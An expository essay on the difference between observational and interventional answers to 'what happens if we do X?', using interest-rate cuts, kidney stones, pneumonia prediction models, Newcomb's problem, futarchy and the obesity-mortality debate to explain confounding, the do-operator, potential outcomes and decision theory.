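# Observational and interventional answers to "What happens if we do X?"

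## Observing an action versus intervening on it

The question "What happens to unemployment if the central bank cuts interest rates?" can be read in two ways. Let X be a rate cut and Y a rise in unemployment. Under the observational reading, the answer is the share of observed rate cuts that are followed by a rise in unemployment. Statisticians write this as P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X has happened. Under the interventional reading, the answer is how likely unemployment would be to rise if someone made the bank cut rates, regardless of the bank's usual reasons for doing so. Statisticians write this as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that an outside action brings about X.

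The observational and interventional answers differ for interest rate cuts because central banks don't cut rates at random moments. A central bank lowers rates to make borrowing cheaper, so that firms invest, households spend and employers keep hiring, and it tends to do this when it fears that hiring is about to weaken. When the Federal Reserve (2025), the central bank of the United States, lowered its target rate by a quarter of a percentage point on 17 September 2025, its rate-setting committee wrote that job gains had slowed, unemployment had edged up and the risks to employment had risen. Someone who knew only about the cut would have been right to worry a little more about jobs. Rate rises, by contrast, tend to come when the job market is solid. By late 2026 the Federal Reserve was raising rates, and *Fed rate hike seen next week, with two on tap in 2027* (Reuters, 2026) reported that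 policymakers had signalled they would keep raising them as long as the job market stayed solid. After news that employers had shed 6,000 jobs in November, traders went from expecting three more quarter-point rises in 2027 to expecting two. In that case, news about jobs changed the expected interest rate, whereas a policymaker considering a cut wants to know how the cut would affect jobs.

The distinction matters for any predictor whose forecasts people use as advice, whether a language model, a statistical model, a prediction market or a human forecaster. It matters a good deal for an AI system that its developers restrict to answering predictive questions, because people who set interest rates, for example, will ask it "what happens to Y if we do X?". Training for accurate forecasts rewards a system for predicting what follows X when X happens in the ordinary course of events, which is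 the observational answer. Bürkner, Scholz and Radev (2022), in *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?*, note that some statistical models built purely for prediction involve no causal assumptions at all. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, makes the stronger claim that no amount of passive observation can by itself answer an interventional question. His example is a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. Its sales records can't answer this, because whatever led to earlier price rises may also have changed how customers behaved. A language model has somewhat more to go on, since its training text includes reports of experiments and economists' explanations of what rate cuts do, but whether it uses them to answer an "if we do X" question has to be tested.

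### The example in numbers

Suppose a central bank meets regularly to set interest rates. At each meeting, the economy is in bad shape with probability 0.3 and in good shape with probability 0.7, and the bank's officials know which. They cut rates with probability 0.9 if the economy is bad and 0.1 if it is good. For each of the four combinations of economy and decision, the table gives the chance that unemployment then rises and the expected number of meetings out of 1,000. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

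| Economy | Decision | Chance that unemployment rises | Meetings per 1,000 | Meetings followed by a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Cut | 0.6 | 270 | 162 |
| Bad | No cut | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |
| Good | Cut | 0.1 | 70 | 7 |
| Good | No cut | 0.2 | 630 | 126 |

In this country, a cut lowers the risk of rising unemployment from 0.8 to 0.6 in a bad economy and from 0.2 to 0.1 in a good one.

Now take the observational reading. The bank cuts at 340 of the 1,000 meetings, and unemployment rises after 162 + 7 = 169 of them, which is 50%. It leaves rates alone at 660 meetings, and unemployment rises after 24 + 126 = 150 of those, which is 23%. In probabilities, the calculation for a cut is

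P(rise | cut) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.169 / 0.34 ≈ 0.50.

So the risk is more than twice as high after a cut as after no cut, in a country where cuts always lower it.

For the interventional reading, imagine that someone makes the bank cut at all 1,000 meetings. The economy is still bad at 300 of them, and unemployment rises after 0.6 × 300 = 180. It is good at the other 700, and unemployment rises after 0.1 × 700 = 70. That makes 250 rises, or 25%. If someone instead stops the bank from ever cutting, the count is 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 700 = 380, or 38%:

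P(rise | do(cut)) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

P(rise | do(no cut)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The observed figures make the cut look harmful by 27 percentage points, and the true effect is a benefit of 13 points.

The reversal arises because most cuts are made in bad economies. Of the 340 meetings with a cut, 270 (79%) fall in a bad economy, compared with only 30 of the 660 meetings without one (5%). The 50% figure is therefore mostly due to bad economies. It is still correct as a forecast, since someone who announced 50% after every cut and 23% after every other meeting would be well calibrated year after year. But a government that used those numbers to decide whether to cut would get the policy backwards.

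Nakamura and Steinsson (2017), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, recall that the Federal Reserve lowered interest rates aggressively in 2008 as evidence of a severe downturn piled up. An economist who simply regressed the change in output on the change in interest rates (fitted a straight line through the two) might conclude that lower rates shrink the economy. But the line would mix the effect of the cuts with the effects of falling house prices and the damage they did to households, firms and banks, which is why the Federal Reserve was cutting rates.

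Doctors' decisions can produce the same reversal. Lopez-Paz (2016), in *From Dependence to Causation*, works through data on two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Treatment A succeeded for 78% of its patients and treatment B for 83%. But A did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% against 69%). A did worse overall because 263 of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with only 80 of B's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Lopez-Paz then estimates how each treatment would do if everyone received it, assuming that stone size is the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the recovery. The estimates are about 83% for A and 78% for B, so A is the better choice for a patient who doesn't know the size of the stone.

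### Confounders, causal graphs and the do-operator

The state of the economy and the size of the stone are both confounders. A confounder influences both whether X happens and how Y turns out, so it can make X and Y move together even when X has no effect on Y. Lopez-Paz mentions a 1999 *Nature* paper by Quinn and colleagues that linked sleeping with the lights on to short sight in children. The better explanation was that short-sighted parents tend to leave the lights on and also tend to have short-sighted children, in which case switching the lights off would not help the child's eyesight.

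Decisions are especially prone to this problem. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, Imbens (2019) notes that economists usually study people who know more than the researcher and who choose with the expected results in mind. The central bank in the example does both. The better its officials are at spotting a bad economy and responding to it, the more an onlooker can infer about the economy from a cut, and the less reliable the raw record is as a guide to what cuts do.

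A causal graph makes the problem easier to see. It has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The interest-rate example needs three arrows: from the economy to the cut, from the economy to unemployment, and from the cut to unemployment. Cuts and unemployment are thus connected by two routes, and P(Y | X) mixes the two. One route is the direct arrow, which is the effect a policymaker cares about. The other runs from the cut back to the economy and then to unemployment.

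To get P(Y | do(X)), we erase every arrow that points into X and leave the others in place. In the example, we erase the arrow from the economy to the cut, because a bank forced to cut is no longer responding to the economy. This removes the detour, so the ordinary conditional probability in the altered graph is the interventional answer. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines this formally. A causal model contains one function for each variable, which determines its value from the values of its causes. The operation do(x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the example, the deleted function is the bank's rule (cut with probability 0.9 if the economy is bad and 0.1 if it is good). The probabilities for the state of the economy (0.3 and 0.7) and all four probabilities in the table stay the same. That is why the calculation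 of the 25% weighted the two states by 0.3 and 0.7 and did not use the 0.9 or the 0.1.

An example from Lopez-Paz shows why observing x and setting x can lead to different predictions of y. Let z be a random number that averages zero, let x = 5z, and let y = x + 5z. If we observe that x is 1, we can infer that z is 0.2, so y = 1 + 1 = 2. If we instead set x to 1, we learn nothing about z, which still averages zero, so y averages 1.

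Keeping "the rest of the model as it was" requires an assumption that Lopez-Paz calls the modularity condition, which is that intervening on one variable leaves the mechanisms behind all the others intact. This is open to doubt for interest rates because, as Nakamura and Steinsson point out, how much a policy move surprises people can change how strongly the economy reacts, and when. A government that ordered its central bank to cut rates in the middle of a boom would surprise many people. The 0.1 in the table, which describes the rare cuts that the bank itself chose to make in good times, might not hold for such a cut.

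A more basic difficulty is that the arrows do not come from the data. Suppose an analyst has the record of the 1,000 meetings, with 169 rises after 340 cuts and 150 rises after 660 decisions not to cut, but no information on the state of the economy. This record fits the country in the example, where the interventional answers are 25% and 38%. It fits equally well a country where the bank cuts at random, so that there is no confounder, and cuts frighten employers into laying people off. In that country the interventional answers are 50% and 23%. The two countries need opposite policies, but the analyst could never distinguish them with more data of the same kind. Pearl calls a causal question identifiable, under a given set of assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also agree on the answer. Here the two models disagree, so the analyst needs another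 assumption or another kind of data.

Imbens accepts this logic but doubts that it helps much in practice. As he reads Pearl's approach, the researcher has to say how the world works, and the method then supplies the answer. He thinks the hard part comes before that, when the researcher has to persuade a sceptical audience that an arrow is absent, because in social life most things that could plausibly affect each other do. This seems right, and it applies to the interest-rate example too. The interventional figures of 25% and 38% depend on the claim that the state of the economy is the only confounder, which we can stipulate for an invented country but would have to argue for in a real one.

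### Potential outcomes

The other standard way to define the interventional reading uses potential outcomes instead of a graph. For each occasion and each possible action x, the potential outcome Y(x) is the value the outcome would take if someone set the action to x, whether or not anyone does. For each meeting of the bank, Y(cut) and Y(no cut) record whether unemployment would rise with a cut and without one. The effect of cutting at that meeting is the difference between them. We observe only the one that matches the bank's decision and never learn the other. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

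Average effects are easier to find than individual effects. Across all 1,000 meetings, Y(cut) is a rise 25% of the time and Y(no cut) is a rise 38% of the time, so a cut lowers the risk of a rise by 13 percentage points on average. Imbens explains how the two notations match. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y(x) over all occasions, while P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome that occurred, over only the occasions when the action was x. In the example, 25% and 50% are therefore both frequencies of a rise in Y(cut), the first over every meeting and the second over the 340 meetings where the bank chose to cut, which were mostly ones where things were going badly anyway.

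A third, harder question is "What would have happened to unemployment if the bank had not cut last spring?" It concerns a single occasion whose actual outcome is already known. Even a perfect experiment on other occasions does not settle it, because nobody can re-run last spring without the cut. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) places such questions a step above interventional ones because they need strictly stronger assumptions or data.

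Potential outcomes go back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who used them in 1923 to analyse randomised experiments. Donald Rubin extended them to non-experimental data from the 1970s onwards, and in 1986 Holland named the result the Rubin causal model. Imbens finds much the same idea in the economics of the 1930s and 1940s, for instance in Jan Tinbergen's distinction between the demand there would be at any imaginable price and the demand at the actual price. Causal graphs descend from Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl largely developed their modern form, including the do-operator. He gives 1995 as the date of the do-calculus, a set of rules for working out when observational data can yield an interventional answer. Proponents of the two approaches have argued at length about which is more useful, but they agree on the distinction between seeing an action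 and performing it. Imbens describes the difference between the approaches at this stage as relatively minor.

### Why random assignment makes the two readings agree

Suppose the bank's officials toss a fair coin at each of the 1,000 meetings to decide whether to make a cut. About half of the 300 meetings in a bad economy get a cut, and so do about half of the 700 in a good one. Unemployment rises after 0.6 × 150 + 0.1 × 350 = 125 of the 500 cuts, which is 25%. It rises after 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 350 = 190 of the 500 decisions not to cut, which is 38%. Counting how often unemployment rose after each decision now gives the interventional answers, without any adjustment for confounders.

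Potential outcomes show exactly which step the coin repairs. Getting from the observational answer to the interventional one takes two equalities:

P(Y | X = cut) = P(Y(cut) | X = cut) = P(Y(cut)).

The equality on the left always holds, because the outcome observed when the bank cuts is Y(cut). The equality on the right holds only if the meetings with a cut are a fair sample of all meetings with respect to Y(cut). It fails when the officials follow their own judgement, with 50% on one side and 25% on the other, but holds when they toss a coin, because the result of the toss is unrelated to how unemployment would respond. In the graph, the coin replaces the arrow from the economy to the cut, which is the arrow that do(cut) would erase. This is why *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* suggests thinking of do(X = x) as a randomised experiment on X.

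The coin doesn't have to be fair, as long as the odds don't depend on anything connected with the outcome. If the officials drew lots that gave a cut 34% of the time, which is how often they cut when using their judgement, about 102 of the 340 cuts would fall in a bad economy and 238 in a good one. Unemployment would rise after about 85 of them, again 25%. Nobody needs a list of the confounders either, because a lottery breaks the link with the state of the economy, an approaching election and any influence that nobody has thought of. This is its great advantage over the method Lopez-Paz used for the kidney stones, which works only for confounders that somebody has identified and measured.

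In a sample as small as ten meetings, a lottery could easily put most of the cuts in the bad economies by chance. Imbens states that the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the lottery. Neyman supplied a formula for how far the estimate from a single lottery is likely to be from the true effect.

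"The Federal Reserve does not randomize when setting interest rates", Nakamura and Steinsson write, and they add that it employs hundreds of economists with doctorates to make its decisions respond as closely as possible to the state of the economy. A central bank should do this, but it means that researchers who study the effects of those decisions have to find rate changes that the economic outlook did not prompt, and convince their colleagues that it did not prompt them.

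## Choosing the reading a decision needs

The reading a person needs depends on whether they have a say in whether X happens. Bystanders have no say but must prepare for X, as investors, insurers and foreign ministries often do, so they need the observational reading. Whoever chooses X normally needs the interventional one.

Suppose a bond trader in the invented country knows nothing about the economy except that the central bank has just announced a rate cut. She needs the observational figure, 50%, because it allows for what the officials probably saw before they cut. A foreign ministry that sees a neighbouring country call up its reserves also needs the observational reading. The call-up may provoke a war, or it may only show that the neighbour expects one, but the ministry should think about evacuating its embassy either way.

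The bank's officials learn nothing about the economy from their own cut, because they knew its state before they voted. They need the chance that unemployment will rise with a cut and the chance that it will rise without one, given the current state of the economy, and the trader's 50% is neither of these.

The right reading depends on how someone uses the forecast, so the same person can need both. The bond trader is a bystander to the rate cut but not to her own trades. If her fund is large enough to move prices, "what happens to the price if we sell?" needs the interventional reading, because the fund's past sales probably came when it had bad news. Similarly, the bank decides on the rate cut but is usually a bystander to the price of oil. An economist who advises the bank has no vote but still counts as a decider, because her forecast matters only through its effect on the bank's decision.

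### Pneumonia and asthma

In a well-known medical case, people making a decision nearly got a forecast suited to an observer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced rules that people could read, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

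Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. But a hospital that sent them home because of their lower death rate would have removed the care that made their risk low.

Unlike the misleading figure in the interest-rate example, which was conditional on an action (the cut), this forecast is conditional only on the patient's characteristics. It assumes doctors will do what they usually do for such a patient. So even a question that doesn't include "if we do X" can get an answer that depends on what people normally do.

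Better accuracy would not have helped. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the neural network gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 86% of cases. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each characteristic, did so in 77%. The researchers still decided not to try the neural networks on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, for instance by deleting asthma from the data, but they couldn't see what similar patterns the networks might contain. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got quicker care and so looked safe to send home. Logistic regression had the asthma problem too, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it.

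Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible but still readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same explanation. They suggest deleting such terms or redrawing them by hand. This removes the dangerous advice, but it doesn't tell a doctor how likely an asthmatic patient is to die if treated at home, and an expert who redraws the term is guessing at that risk.

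In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that making these predictions improves a model's score on test patients, because those patients also received the usual care. He also applies something close to the bystander test, writing that the unedited pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer that only pays the bills is a bystander to the treatment. If it started refusing to pay for intensive care for "low-risk" asthmatics, it would become a decider, and the model would mislead it.

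### Predicting outcomes under hypothetical treatments

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, argue that the pneumonia case is typical of how researchers build medical prediction models. Some put the treatment into the model as one more predictor. A New Zealand model for heart disease and stroke, built on records of more than 400,000 people, gives a certain female smoker an 11% risk over five years if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 8% if she doesn't. It would be a mistake for her to stop taking them. The likely reason for the gap is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, both led doctors to prescribe the drugs and raised the risk.

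Other researchers use only patients who had the same treatment. One review covered 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung bypass machine. All 58 used only patients who went on the machine, but the stated main purpose of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to put a patient on it. These data don't show what happens to similar patients without the machine.

Another option is to ignore treatment altogether, as in the pneumonia project. The developers of QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to offer statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), ignored that some people in their data later started taking statins. A patient may therefore look safe without statins partly because similar patients went on to take them. *From algorithms to action*, an article on cancer care, explains that such models estimate the chance of an outcome if we keep making treatment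 decisions as we always have.

A misleading model may still appear accurate after doctors begin to use it, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving six months. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive that long with or without radiotherapy, while patients with fast-growing tumours survive 40% of the time with it and 20% without it. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict 70% and 40%. The hospital then stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, the only ones radiotherapy was helping, and their survival falls to 20%. The gap between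 the two groups has widened from 30 points to 50, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

Comparing the predicted 40% with the actual 20% would show that something had changed. But the same kind of error would appear if the hospital had used a model to save lives, because patients predicted to die would then survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that if a model's probabilities are right both before and after doctors start using it, the model cannot have changed what happened to patients, so it was not useful for the doctors' decisions.

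The alternative is to predict the risk under each treatment the doctor is considering. Van Geloven and colleagues say that ordinary prediction methods can do this only with data from randomised trials, which tend to be small and to exclude many kinds of patient. With routine records, researchers also need data on whatever led doctors to start or stop a treatment, and causal methods to adjust for it. The predictions are also hard to check, because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates when each treated patient would have had the outcome without treatment, then scores the predictions against those estimates. This is sensible, but the score is only as good as the estimates. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) reviews models that simulate how patients would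 fare under other courses of treatment. It accepts them as an aid to choosing policies only if their builders give first priority to uncertainty, confounding and whether the data contain similar patients who got each of the treatments.

In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) object to an article's claim that any non-causal prediction model "may be futile at best". They argue that these models aim to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, not to show what would change it. They have a point, because a risk forecast can help with a decision if the treatment's effect is estimated separately. *Making predictions under interventions* describes the usual reasoning behind offering statins to people whose ten-year risk is above 10%, which is that the benefit tends to grow with the risk while the harms stay about the same. If trials showed that a drug cut everyone's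 risk by a quarter, it would take three percentage points off a risk of 12% but only one off a risk of 4%. The forecast then shows who has most to gain, and the trials provide the interventional part. To work properly, however, this approach needs a forecast of the risk without the drug, which QRISK3 doesn't quite give.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

In medicine, people agree that a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know its effect. Philosophers disagree about whether an action's effects are always what should matter to the person choosing it. Causal decision theorists, such as Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, say they are. Evidential decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, say you should choose the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken.

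Both theories score an action A by averaging the values V(O) of its possible outcomes O, and they differ in the probabilities they use as weights. Jeffrey used ordinary conditional probabilities:

evidential value of A = sum over outcomes of P(O | A) × V(O)

Gibbard and Harper replaced P(O | A) with the probability that O would result if you were to do A. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces how later versions, including Lewis's, build on the same idea, and one modern version uses P(O | do(A)). Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, express the difference in terms of K, which is everything that your action does not influence. An evidential theorist weights each possible K by P(K | A), and a causal theorist weights it by P(K). For the central bank, K is the state of the economy, and weighting by P(K) gives the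 interventional answer.

The two theories conflict in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In the version in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011), you may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Someone who predicts such choices correctly about 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if they predicted you would take both.

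On the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so taking one is better. On the causal calculation, your choice can't change what is already in the box, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever probability you give to the million being there. With these sums, the two calculations disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

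People who take both boxes ("two-boxers") have a good argument, which Kment sets out in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. If you could see into the opaque box, you would take both boxes whether it was full or empty. You already know this, so, the argument goes, you should take both now. One-boxers answer that they tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers don't. Wolfgang Schwarz compares this to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. Lewis accepted that one-boxers do better but thought they were being rewarded in advance for being irrational. He called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

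### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

A more everyday example is the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and is correlated with cancer only because a lesion (a gene, in some versions) causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Someone who would enjoy smoking might as well smoke. But smokers get cancer more often, so under evidential decision theory it seems she shouldn't, which most people find absurd.

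Ellery Eells's reply in 1982, the "tickle defence", was that the lesion can affect her choice only through her desires, and she can tell what she desires. In an invented population of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion, and 180 of those crave cigarettes. Of the 800 without it, 80 crave them. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 5% of the others. Of the people with the craving, 70% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody else smokes. Overall, 36% of smokers and 9% of non-smokers get cancer. But a woman who notices that she has the craving should compare herself only with the 260 people who share it. Among them, 36% get cancer whether they smoke or not. Once she takes the craving into account, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion, so the ordinary conditional probability gives her the causal answer.

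Evidential theory looks much better in this light, because its proponents don't have to act on the raw record. Jeffrey's formula uses the chooser's own probabilities, given everything she knows. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that this amounts to holding the confounder fixed, whether or not evidential theorists describe it that way. Jeffrey's proposal to evaluate each option as though you had already decided on it works in much the same way.

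The defence fails if the lesion affects the choice in some way that the craving doesn't reveal. If the figures above hold, except that among people with the craving, 90% of those with the lesion give in to it and only 30% of the others do, then 44% of the cravers who smoke get cancer, compared with 16% of those who hold out. The woman knows about her craving, but whether she gives in to it is still evidence about the lesion. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem. You can notice your inclination to take one box or two and allow for it, but if the prediction also depends on whether you will follow through on that inclination, you can't allow for that part. People may also be wrong about their own motives, and the defence doesn't help an outside predictor who doesn't know what the chooser has noticed about herself.

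### Newer cases against both theories

Isaacs and Levinstein think that Newcomb's problem is a poor test, since other theories also favour one box, for different reasons. In their case, kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner. A light in his cell will flash twice. Each flash is red with probability 90% if he is going to be tortured and 10% if he isn't, and is otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too. He forgets everything between the flashes, and he knows that he would make the same choice each time. If he sees red and is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, he should be less sure, because the red light might be the second one, which he rigged himself. Paying is therefore better news, so on evidential theory he should pay, even though paying doesn't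 affect whether he is tortured. This seems to me a convincing example of paying for good news, but it rests on a contested view of what people should believe when they have lost track of time, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument fails on a rival view.

In Vassend's more ordinary example, your computer freezes now and then, no repair shop is nearby, and you know nothing about computers. It seems obvious that you should leave it alone, because leaving it alone won't change how it works and tinkering will probably make it worse. Vassend shows that these two reasons can't both be true if "change" means a change in conditional probability. Suppose the computer has a 90% chance of working next month if you leave it alone and 50% if you tinker, and there is a 20% chance that you will tinker. Its overall chance of working is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Conditioning on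 leaving it alone raises that chance to 90%, so on the evidential account leaving it alone makes a difference. On the causal account, you compare tinkering with the undisturbed computer, and both reasons hold.

An evidential theorist can answer that 90% is more than 50%, so the theory still gives the right advice. Vassend objects that the theory can't express why the advice is right, though it is fair to doubt how much that matters. The example does give a practical warning about reading forecasts. A forecast of 82% for the computer already allows for the chance that you will interfere, so it is not a forecast of what happens if you do nothing.

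Causal theory has awkward cases too. Kment discusses one by Arif Ahmed in which you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. Raising your arm and keeping it down are both bets on whether the past had already determined that you would keep it down. If it had, raising your arm wins $10 and keeping it down wins $1. If it had not, raising your arm loses $1 and keeping it down loses $10. Raising your arm pays $9 more either way, so causal theory favours raising it. But if you raise it, the past had not determined that you would keep it down, so you are certain to lose $1, whereas if you keep it down, you are certain to win $1.

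Kment proposes using the evidential method on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your choice, using the causal method on the assumption that they don't, and averaging the results according to how likely you think each assumption is. In *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who isn't sure which theory is right should hedge by giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. They argue that this will lead her to follow evidential theory even if she thinks causal theory is a good deal more likely to be true.

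### Causal advice from conditional probabilities

In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed another way to settle the dispute, which keeps Jeffrey's formula but changes what it is conditional on. You ask how likely the outcome is given that an intervention makes you take both boxes, rather than given only that you take them. An intervention comes from outside the system, so it normally isn't correlated with anything it doesn't cause, including the predictor's earlier guess. The formula then favours taking both boxes.

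Stern is sympathetic to this view but finds gaps in it. Suppose you are pregnant and an oracle has told you your baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better on average if their mothers smoked, because smoking then explains the low weight, which otherwise may be caused by a dangerous genetic condition. Given the oracle's prediction, even a random decision to smoke would be evidence that the baby doesn't have the condition, though it would do nothing to remove it. Conditional probabilities can therefore mislead anyone who already knows something about the results of an action, even if the action is random.

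Stern's remedy is that a choice is genuine only if, just before you make it, the objective chances don't favour any of your options. This would rescue the proposal, but he leaves open whether it is true. The condition looks hard for a central bank to meet, since the officials in the example cut rates 90% of the time when the economy is bad.

### When a market makes the decision

The dispute matters in practice to organisations that base their decisions on forecasts. Under a proposal called futarchy, a government would set up betting markets on how well the country would do under each policy, and adopt the policy with the higher price. These conditional markets refund all trades if the policy doesn't go ahead, so traders care only about what happens in the cases where it does. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, argued that such markets therefore can't guide anyone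 who follows causal decision theory. According to *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, Caspar Oesterheld made the link to the philosophical debate in 2017 by observing that futarchy implements evidential decision theory.

Decision markets can lead an organisation to follow evidential decision theory, as Newcomb's problem shows. Suppose the organisation opens one market on its winnings if it takes one box and another on its winnings if it takes both. Traders who trust the predictor would price the first at about $990,000 and the second at about $11,000, so the organisation would take one box. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that even without a market, a learner who repeats whatever has gone well before also ends up following evidential theory.

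An evidential theorist might welcome this, but traders can only take account of what they know. In the smoking example, the woman got sensible advice from conditional probabilities because she took her own craving into account. If a government has reasons for choosing a policy that the traders can't see, even an evidential theorist in that government shouldn't use the market price as their probability.

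## Saying exactly what doing X means

A company's board wonders whether its share price will fall if it fires the chief executive. The board makes the decision, so it needs the interventional reading, P(fall | do(fire)). But "fire" covers many actions. The board may have a successor ready or nobody in mind. It may act just after good annual results or in the middle of a scandal, and it may announce a retirement or an inquiry. The question "Will the war end sooner if we impose a no-fly zone?" is just as vague. A government might only declare the zone, or it might start by bombing every radar station in the country.

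Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 otherwise similar companies fired their chief executives. Seventy named a successor the same day, and a year later the shares were lower at 14 of them (20%). The other 30 had nobody lined up, and the shares were lower at 15 of those (50%). The figure for all 100 companies is 29%, which is wrong both for a board with a successor ready and for a board without one. If a lottery had chosen which companies fired their chief executives, and 70% of those had a successor ready, the result would still be 29%. Random assignment removes confounding, but the result still describes the mixture of actions people took.

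### Consistency and versions of a treatment

Statisticians call these different actions versions of a treatment. The consistency condition excludes the problem. It requires that if the action on some occasion was x, then the outcome on that occasion was Y(x). The interest-rate example relied on this condition to go from P(Y | X = cut) to P(Y(cut) | X = cut). That step is trivially true as long as "cut" names a single action, but if a cut can be a quarter of a point or two points, Y(cut) may have two values for the same meeting.

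Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, split the assumption into two parts, that the treatment has no hidden versions and that the outcome that arises naturally is the same as the outcome an intervention would produce. Both parts can fail for a treatment like "starting breastfeeding", an example from *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*. Some mothers who start go on for at least three months, others stop sooner, and some also use formula. Mothers who start because a hospital urged them to may not carry on in the same way as mothers who chose to. If they don't, the weights of babies whose mothers chose to start are a poor guide to what the hospital's campaign would achieve.

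Sometimes only one side of a comparison is vague. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that donor livers differ in quality, so "transplant" has many versions, whereas "no transplant" has only one. When a board considers firing its chief executive, the alternative is usually vague too, because not firing him today could mean backing him in public or firing him in three months.

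VanderWeele (2018) proposes that a hypothetical intervention is well defined if the action, the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature together determine the outcome, or at least its probabilities. That is a demanding standard, and *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* accepts that perhaps nothing epidemiologists study satisfies consistency in the strictest sense. It recommends being explicit about which variations of an intervention an estimate includes. Variations that make no meaningful difference to the effect are harmless, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes. For example, a study of job loss does not need to specify the typeface of the dismissal letter.

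When defining X for a decision, it makes sense to stop adding detail once further detail could not change the choice. Extra detail also leaves fewer past cases to learn from. Many companies have fired a chief executive, but few have done so with an outside successor lined up and a takeover bid pending.

### The dispute over the effect of obesity

Epidemiologists have argued about this problem for years, mostly over obesity. Many studies have estimated a strong effect of obesity on death rates. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that these studies don't specify how anyone's weight would change. Different ways of reaching the same body mass index (weight relative to height) could leave the same person with different chances of dying, which would violate consistency. Hernán lists "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" among questions that people take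 for granted but that aren't good scientific questions.

In an invented example, a group of obese people has a 10% risk of dying within ten years, and weighing 15 kilograms less would by itself lower that to 8%. If they lose the weight by exercising, their hearts also get fitter, and the risk falls to 7%. If they lose it through surgery, the operation kills a few of them, and the risk is 8.5%. If they lose it by taking up heavy smoking, the risk might rise to 12%. Hernán and Taubman would say that "the effect of losing 15 kilograms" has no single value here.

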